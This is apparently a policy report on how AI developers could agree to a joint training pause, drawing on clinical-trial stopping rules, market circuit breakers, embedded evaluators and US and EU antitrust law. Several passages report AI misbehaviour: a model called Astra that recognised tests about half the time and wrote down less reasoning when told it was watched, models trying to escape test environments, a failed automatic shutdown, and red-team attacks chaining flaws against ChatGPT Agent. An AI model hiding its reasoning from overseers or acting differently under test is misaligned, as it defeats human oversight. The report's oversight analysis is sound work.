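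The boards' independence also took time to establish. Before the FDA issued guidance in 2006, sponsors often tried to appoint their own employees to the boards or have them sit in on meetings with access to unblinded results, according to Cytel, a company that sells services for clinical trials.

### Why repeated looks need stricter tests

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. But if they test the data several times as they accumulate and stop at the first significant result, they have several chances to be wrong. Pocock calculated that when two treatments are equally good, testing five times raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%, and testing 20 times raises it to 25%. Five independent tests would raise it to 23%, but the results of tests in a trial tend to agree because each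 test includes all the earlier patients.

Statisticians compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each look. They measure it with a z-score, the difference between two groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference. A single test at the 5% level requires a z-score of 1.96. Pocock's method uses the same higher threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls as data accumulate.

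The table uses the z-scores in the University of Washington lecture for five equally spaced looks, with the matching two-sided p-values in brackets. The last two columns apply them to an invented trial of 1,000 patients in two equal groups, with 200 more patients completing treatment before each look. If n patients in each group have completed treatment and a share p of all patients die, the gap in deaths needed to stop is

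gap = z × √(2np(1 − p))

Here p is 20%, and the table rounds each gap up to a whole number.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming | Pocock | Gap in deaths needed, O'Brien–Fleming | Gap in deaths needed, Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.562 (0.000005) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 26 | 14 |
| 2 | 3.226 (0.0013) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 26 | 20 |
| 3 | 2.634 (0.0084) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 26 | 24 |
| 4 | 2.281 (0.0225) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 26 | 28 |
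| 5 | 2.040 (0.0414) | 2.413 (0.0158) | 26 | 31 |

Both methods keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule in effect requires the same gap of 26 deaths at every look, which is very large among the first 200 patients but modest among 1,000. Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early and harder to reach a positive result at the end. According to the lecture, Pocock himself recommends against it because its strict final test means a trial needs more patients.

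The choice of stopping rule can change a trial's conclusion. Pocock's paper describes a lymphoma trial comparing two drug combinations, in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one and 31 of 59 on the other. The z-score was 2.06, which would be significant in a single test but not at the last of five analyses under his rule, so he called the result "interesting but inconclusive". It would have been narrowly significant under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. Researchers therefore have to choose a rule before they see the data, and under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a reporting guideline, they should explain their stopping rules when they publish.

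### Two trials that stopped early

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that prevent irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Irregular heartbeats predict sudden death, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In April 1989 the trial's board recommended stopping two of them, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking either drug had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. A developer could make a similar mistake if it judged a model's safety only by a test score that usually goes along with safe behaviour.

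The Physicians' Health Study stopped its test of aspirin for the opposite reason. About 22,000 American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo every other day. Over an average of five years, 139 doctors in the aspirin group had heart attacks, compared with 239 in the placebo group. The board recommended ending this part of the study in late 1987 so that everyone could benefit. But the researchers had also wanted to know whether aspirin prevented deaths from heart disease and stroke, and there were too few of these to tell, with 81 in the aspirin group and 83 in the placebo group.

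Critics also argue that trials stopped early for benefit exaggerate that benefit, because a lucky run of results makes a trial more likely to cross the stopping boundary. If a trial has about a 90% chance of detecting a treatment's true effect by the end, the observed effect must be about 1.6 times the true one to cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the second of five looks. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 others on the same questions. The relative risk of a bad outcome was on average 29% lower in the trials that stopped early. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, since trials that run to the end include those with unlucky early results.

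Stopping a trial early for harm raises the same statistical problem, but continuing is more harmful, because a board that waits for a precise estimate of how many people a drug kills has to let more of them die. Boards can therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit, and developers could likewise require less evidence to start a short pause than to end a long one.

### What carries over to an AI pause

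A circuit breaker needs a number that everyone accepts, such as the S&P 500, which any trader can see and no single trader sets. Even so, the MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index as a backup. It also preferred an index to the price of any one traded product, because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort a single price. AI developers have no agreed measure, and each runs many of its own tests. They could copy these safeguards by combining several tests into one score and having two outside organisations calculate it, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

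A circuit breaker also needs someone who can stop everyone. Traders can't get round a halt because the exchanges stop accepting trades. The US exchanges are competitors, like AI developers. If one stayed open while the others closed, sellers would go there, so they all adopted the same rules and had the SEC approve them. An exchange that broke those rules would be trading in full view of its customers, but an AI developer could continue training in its own data centre without anyone outside noticing. A cloud company could cut off a developer that rents its chips, but Google supplies its own computing, so it would have to enforce the halt on itself.

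Restarting automatically after a short time makes sense in a market, because the halt itself gives investors time to think. Waiting does not make an AI model safer unless somebody uses the time to repair it. The short automatic pause suggested earlier could still work for AI, because it would give investigators time to check an alarm. A long stop should have a much higher threshold than a short pause. If the two were as close as China's triggers, a developer that had just resumed work would have reason to train as much as possible before the long stop. Developers might also rush to start large runs before the first pause, so the pause should apply to runs in progress as well as new ones.

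Rules for restarting are easier to apply to AI development. The exchanges rehearse their halts four times a year. While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, they found that their plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall differed, and they have since adopted a common procedure. Since October 2020, some futures have resumed trading five minutes before shares to give investors an indication of prices. Developers could rehearse stopping a large training run, saving its state and confirming to other developers that it had stopped. A rehearsal might have caught a fault like OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September 2026.

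The trial boundaries apply only where researchers repeatedly measure the same thing. A safety team could use them to monitor how often one model tries to escape its testing environment, though it would also need a rate to compare with, such as an earlier model's. The boundaries don't apply directly to tests of different models, but developers could instead limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole year. If they allow a 5% chance of any false alarm in 20 independent tests, each test can have a false-positive rate of only about 0.26%. Each test would then miss 42% of dangerous models if those models' scores average three standard deviations above those of safe ones, as in the earlier example. Medicine's 5% convention is therefore too strict for a trigger that starts only a short pause.

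The problem of repeated looks is most serious at the end of a pause, when a developer wants permission to resume. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each safety test, ten attempts give it up to a 40% chance of passing at least once. An alarming first score is also likely to be partly bad luck, so the model may do better on a retest even if nobody has fixed anything. An agreement should limit the number of attempts and, like the O'Brien–Fleming rule, require much stronger evidence for an early restart than for a later one.

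A single monitoring board could also examine confidential test results from several AI developers and tell them only whether to continue, so that no company would have to show its results to a rival. The FDA Law Blog notes that recommending an end to a clinical trial may require more evidence than reporting a serious risk to the FDA. An AI board could likewise report a worrying result to the other signatories before it had enough evidence to recommend a pause.

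A board like those in clinical trials may have less influence over AI developers. A drug company that ignored its board would still need doctors to treat its trial patients and, eventually, the FDA to approve its drug. An AI developer needs no such approval to continue training, and it could lose its lead by following the board's advice. To give a board's recommendations similar force, developers would have to agree beforehand either that a recommended pause takes effect unless they publish their reasons for rejecting it, or that the board can order the pause itself.

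## Deciding who may declare a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves declared all their 2026 pauses and decided when to resume or review the delay. A joint pause needs a body outside the companies to declare it, because no developer will trust a rival to judge both of their models. No frontier developer is known to have given an outsider that power. The closest any has come is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

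### The promise of employee-like access

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit a permanent team of evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Without them, he argues, nobody could verify a promise to slow down. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

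Anthropic committed to the plan at once. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman called employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would grant it too. This went well beyond earlier practice. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had only run informal pilots with companies and had no formal arrangements for access.

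The companies then had to negotiate terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies still wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

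On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets out the main terms.

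| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and assess whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with less access than METR |
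| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and staff only |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
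| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's evaluators can have access to resources including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can also decide what to look for within the training run it is assessing, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

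But the terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a dangerous shortcut would have good reason to keep quiet.

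thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Three safety researchers who had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI also consider the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. They may hold a grievance, but one of them had watched evaluators bargain with the company over small improvements in access. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

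Anthropic has come closer to its promise, though thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept it, because each has intellectual property to hide. The team's size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). The investigation after the Hugging Face attack supports his view. Three outside researchers had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

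### Why an evaluator's report stops nobody

The published terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic don't let METR halt a training run or delay a release. METR may publicly question any redaction, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but US banking agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and no agency with that power backs METR.

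A critical report can embarrass a company into acting but cannot force it to. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that, in METR's view, revealed little about the overall risk. Anthropic had reason to answer the criticism, but the review did not oblige it to slow any of its work.

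Publication is also slow. METR and Redwood Research finished their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring on 11 August but did not publish a summary until 22 October, ten weeks later. A developer could do a lot of training in that time. The review covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

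Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to gathering evidence than to declaring a pause. They could confirm that a test crossed the agreed threshold, or that a company had stopped, and report this to a separate body with the power to act. Staff may also speak more freely to evaluators who cannot shut down their project.

### Designing the declaring body

Signatories would first have to settle who appoints the members of the body that declares a pause. At present Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which allows a company to pick a lenient one. A government testing institute could instead draw up a list of candidates, and each developer could strike a few names from it. Members would then serve fixed terms, and no developer could remove them over a decision it disliked.

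The body that declares a pause needs to see any evidence of whether the conditions for starting or lifting it have been met, including failed tests and records of computing use. It doesn't need the model's weights or full design. Evaluators inside each company could examine the most sensitive material and report only the relevant facts, so developers would not have to reveal secrets to a panel that also deals with their rivals. For this to work, staff must be able to approach the evaluators in private. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

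An advisory body is easier to set up, but an AI developer could ignore it more easily than a drug company can ignore the board monitoring its clinical trial. A body that can order a pause needs a contract with a deposit or penalty for any developer that refuses to stop. Signatories could combine the two by letting the body order a pause of a few days on its own authority and recommend anything longer, though rivals would be unwise to rely on a developer following the recommendation.

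The voting rule affects how often a panel makes mistakes. In a hypothetical panel of five, each member recognises a real danger 80% of the time, wrongly condemns a safe model 10% of the time, and errs independently of the others.

| Votes needed to pause | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| 2 | 99% | 8% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
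| 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Requiring a unanimous vote would let two thirds of dangerous models through. It would be reasonable to require two votes for a short pause and three for a long one. In practice, panel members would read the same evidence and often make the same mistake, so a panel would do worse than the table's figures.

The example also shows why appointments matter. If two of the five members always vote against a pause, a rule requiring three votes catches only 51% of dangerous models instead of 94%. A rule requiring two votes still catches 90%. Developers should probably have no vote, since the company under review would want to continue and an unaffected rival might want to stop it.

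The body may have to act within hours. In September, a training run at OpenAI continued for more than two hours after the alarm because the shutdown failed. No panel can meet that quickly. An automatic shutdown should come first. A member on call should then be able to order a stop of, say, three days, and the full panel should have to extend or cancel it by the end of that period.

A paused company will want to appeal. A second panel could hear the case within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, and decide whether the first panel applied the agreed test correctly. The pause should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise any company could gain ten days of training by filing a hopeless one.

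The body that may declare a pause also needs funding. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it will fund Accenture's work directly, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Self-funding removes the conflict of interest but favours small teams. Signatories could instead pay several years' fees in advance into a common fund, so that no developer could cut the body's income after an unwelcome decision.

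### Who could fill the role

A single auditor that contracts separately with each developer could start soonest. Alaga and Schuett describe this as one version of coordinated pausing. METR is the obvious candidate. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined developers' internal AI agents using models and information the companies shared, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. But its access varies by company, and each contract can lapse. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would rule out a shared auditor unless it kept a separate team at each. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* also refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", and if all developers relied on one organisation, its mistakes would affect them all.

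An industry association would know the technology and could agree on tests quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, already lets developers share safety research and information about threats. But its members fund it, and its founders did not give it power to inspect a company without consent or to order a pause. It could host a common test or circulate an alarm, but to declare a pause it would need new rules and a panel its members didn't control.

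Government testing institutes don't depend on the developers for money. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models together since 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software skills, and found that attackers could get the model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. The following year, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The flaws looked useless at first because of the product's security design, but when CAISI's team combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, it broke in about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

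The institutes have much of the necessary skill, and the British one can warn ministers directly. But they test models under voluntary agreements that give them no power to hold one back. They also answer to politicians, so an American institute might hesitate to declare a pause that the White House opposed. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

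A government could license private evaluators to do the work. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market in which companies must hire a licensed private regulator and the state checks the regulators' results. Competition between evaluators could improve their methods, but companies might look for the most lenient one. A comment in the LessWrong thread *evhub's shortform* suggests a simpler way to take the choice away from developers. Governments would build secure reading rooms, like those for classified documents, where evaluators could study new models early. Evaluators would then need permission from the state instead of the company.

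An international body is the candidate most likely to be acceptable to both American and Chinese developers. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect and restrict the most capable systems. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't force a country to stop, so an AI authority would need stronger powers. Setting one up would also take years of negotiation.

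For a pause among a few American companies, the most practical option is probably a small panel that the developers agree by contract to obey. Its members would be drawn from an institute's list, and its evidence would come from embedded evaluators. The panel could begin work without a new law, but it would depend on the developers' willingness to sign, and the weakest evaluator's access would limit what the panel could learn.

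### How such a body fails

An evaluator can come to share the interests of the company it watches. The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and an unregulated evaluator has fewer defences against this than a public agency. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group when Anthropic appointed Accenture as an evaluator, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

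None of this proves that either evaluator's judgement has suffered. The warning signs would be a long run of approvals and critics losing their access. Anthropic gave METR the fullest access five months after METR had publicly faulted the company's report, which is some evidence to the contrary.

A body may also fail because a false alarm would cost it more than a missed danger. If a mistaken pause costs its members F in lawsuits and lost reputation, and a missed danger costs them M, they do best to declare a pause only when the probability of danger exceeds

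F / (F + M)

If the people who can declare a pause expect a needless one to be four times as bad for them as a missed danger, they will wait until they are 80% sure of the danger. For the public, the missed danger may be nine times as bad as the needless pause, so a 10% chance would justify stopping. Members who fear being blamed for a needless pause will keep requesting further tests without reaching a decision, while training goes on. Signatories could reduce this fear by protecting members from lawsuits, and could require a decision by a fixed date.

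Secrecy can prevent a body from explaining a sound decision. After their summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo has better terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold the evidence behind a finding, but not simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. A verdict without reasons is a warning sign, especially if readers can't tell what is missing, and rivals asked to stop because of it may suspect a mistake or a favour to someone else. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could at least confirm that the published conclusion follows from it.

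A company may also release a model despite a warning from its testers. 80,000 Hours says that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The model had recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The sign of this failure is a release that follows an unresolved warning the company has not publicly answered. But the testers had not found that Astra was dangerous, so a pause rule that required proof of danger would not have applied. An agreement would have to say that a model also fails when its evaluators cannot tell whether it is safe.

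## Keeping a joint pause within competition law

Giving a panel the power to stop several AI developers would require a contract between competitors, and such contracts draw scrutiny under competition law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed slowing AI, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers had no signed agreement to cite as evidence, but a real joint pause would create one.

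### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary contracts, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

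Courts apply the stricter per se rule to a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output. They presume these agreements are harmful and don't consider justifications for them. A customer who sues has to prove little more than the agreement and a resulting loss.

A pause resembles an output restriction because developers would agree not to make or release products that each would otherwise sell. Even if they kept selling their existing models, perhaps in growing quantities, customers would wait longer for better ones, and competition law protects innovation as well as quantity.

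The Justice Department can prosecute per se antitrust violations as crimes, though it normally does so only in clear cases such as secret price-fixing. Customers can claim three times their losses, and each defendant is liable for the whole amount. If a pause by four developers cost each developer's customers $10 million, or $40 million in total, a court could order any one of the four to pay $120 million.

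*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is one of the two most relevant Supreme Court decisions. The association that runs American college sport had limited the number of football games that colleges could televise. The Court wrote that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason instead because teams can't play a sport at all unless they agree on some rules. It still held that the television plan was illegal. Developers could cite the case to argue against the per se rule, but a joint pause could still be illegal under the rule of reason.

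*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethics code that banned engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A developer that defends a pause because racing makes AI dangerous would make much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. However, a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mostly in scale.

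### The legal risk of each kind of pause

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. The risk is lowest when each developer decides for itself whether to pause, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. The subscribers who sued in September accept that each company may slow down on its own.

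A promise can stop being unilateral when it needs a rival's cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement.

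Conditional promises carry a similar risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, accused the coupon publisher Valassis of using an earnings call to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. A company that announces "we will pause if our rivals do" could face the same accusation, and a rival's public agreement could look like acceptance. The September lawsuit relies on this kind of evidence. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the allegation that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind confirmed their agreement with Amodei on the day he published his essay. But general support for a slower pace does not commit any company to stop anything in particular, which weakens the claim.

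A formal pausing agreement is the riskiest version, because developers would promise one another in writing to curtail research and supply. Even an assurance contract that never takes effect could create legal risk. According to a Justice Department manual quoted by Felstead, the agreement itself is the offence in a criminal case, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone acted on it. If the contract still needed a fourth signature to take effect, developers could argue that nobody had yet promised to pause, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that defence.

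Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor easier to defend. An independent auditor and objective tests would help developers argue for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and separate contracts don't necessarily prevent a court from finding an agreement between rivals. In 2000, in a case against Toys "R" Us, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had colluded even though each had dealt only with the retailer. Each had agreed to restrict what it sold to warehouse clubs on the understanding that its competitors would do the same. A conditional pause depends on the same kind of understanding. An auditor could avoid the problem by stopping only the developer whose model had failed, but then there would be no joint pause.

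A legal mandate removes the antitrust problem, because companies that stop work to obey a law are not conspiring. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. But informal approval from officials offers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have protected them, because they had not used the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity. Developers therefore couldn't rely on the voluntary White House Accord to make a pause lawful.

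### A working pause proves its own agreement

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also prove an agreement exists. Developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections, and penalties for breaking the pause, and a plaintiff could use these same clauses to show who agreed to what. The deposits, notice periods and binding panel suggested earlier all have this drawback. Vague statements about pacing are much harder to attack in court, but rivals can't rely on them.

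A joint pause is hardest to defend under the per se rule, where proof of an agreement nearly decides the case. Under the rule of reason, the developers could point to a narrow trigger, independent tests and a fixed end date as evidence that they had restricted competition no more than necessary. But they would have to draft the agreement before knowing which rule a court would apply.

### Arguments that a pause would survive

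David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. For example, partners who set up a business may promise not to compete with it. Courts judge such promises under the rule of reason.

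How well this argument works depends on whether there is a joint project. If four developers find the same flaw in their models, set up a joint team to repair it, and hold back the affected models for 30 days while the team works, the delay is part of the repair. A general slowdown meant to give society time to adapt would be harder to connect to a joint project.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had limited their own options by talking about slowing down. He said they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly says that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research with independent timelines. But better wording won't help if the companies have secretly agreed on their timelines,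 and if the timelines really are independent, a rival doesn't have to slow down.

A plaintiff could also argue that the companies didn't need an agreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work independently in 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the antitrust division, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. Developers could reply that they can pause alone for two weeks, but that doing so for a year would mean giving up the lead.

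Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In one such case, makers of steel electrical conduit claimed that plastic conduit was a fire risk and packed a 1980 standards meeting with people recruited to vote against it. A jury found the makers liable, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying.

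Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving people confidence in its safety work (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that the companies needed no waiver to discuss it (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Altman and Lehane are probably right about safety talks and joint tests. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and warnings about a model's flaws are similar. But Mondaq notes that this policy doesn't necessarily cover discussions about release dates or the pace of development.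 Altman's statement doesn't contradict Felstead's warning, because Altman was not claiming that rivals may agree to stop training.

### European law

Developers that sell in the European Union would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. The article's examples include agreements to limit "technical development". A concerted practice can be looser than a contract. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU officials investigating pricing software believe they can act on concerted practices or exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

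An agreement between competitors to limit technical progress can break EU competition law even if it doesn't mention prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirements. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas an AI pause would hold back one that might cause harm.

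Article 101 has an exemption that US law lacks. An agreement is lawful if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It includes only restrictions that are indispensable to the benefit.
- It doesn't allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

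In 1999 the Commission applied an earlier version of the exemption to an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It allowed the agreement because buyers would save on electricity, and it estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

The same reasoning could support a narrow AI pause. Customers would share the benefit of avoiding a disaster, and developers could still compete on price and service. The companies would find it harder to show that the restrictions were indispensable, because they would need evidence that separate pauses could not achieve the same result. Nor can anybody estimate how much a three-month pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe nearly as well as the Commission could estimate how much electricity a better washing machine would save.

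Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions and prove it if challenged. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new questions. A US waiver would not bind the Commission, so a worldwide pause would need a separate European analysis.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how legal threats can weaken a voluntary agreement before any court rules on it. The United Nations helped launch the alliance in 2021, and at its peak it had more than 140 member banks. Members promised to set targets for reducing the emissions linked to their lending and investment. Each bank set its own targets, so the arrangement restricted competition much less than a joint pause would.

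In October 2022, 19 US state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their part in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Republican politicians argued that banks that acted together against fossil fuel companies could be breaking antitrust law. All six banks left the alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, and large banks in Canada and Europe followed. The remaining members loosened their climate commitments in April 2025, but the alliance closed that October.

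The American banks faced pressures other than antitrust. They stayed for two years after receiving the demands, and left within five weeks of one another after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Texas had threatened to deny public contracts to banks that it accused of boycotting energy companies. Insurers reacted more directly to antitrust risk. Munich Re cited it when leaving a similar insurance alliance in March 2023, and many other members left that spring after 23 attorneys general wrote to them. Brazil's competition authority has also investigated the Soy Moratorium, grain traders' joint refusal to buy soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon.

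AI developers might be more committed to a pause than banks were to climate targets, especially if their leaders believe that people could lose control of AI. But the developers would be giving up much more, and there are fewer of them. The banking alliance lasted nine months without its six largest American members, while a pause among four developers might end if one left. The banks' loose commitments didn't protect them from political attack, so developers can't assume that a vague agreement would protect them.

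### Remedies and their status

Felstead and others have suggested several ways to reduce the legal risk. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Remedy | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Private plaintiffs and states could still sue | Inquiry opened in February and comments closed in May; no replacement guidelines known |
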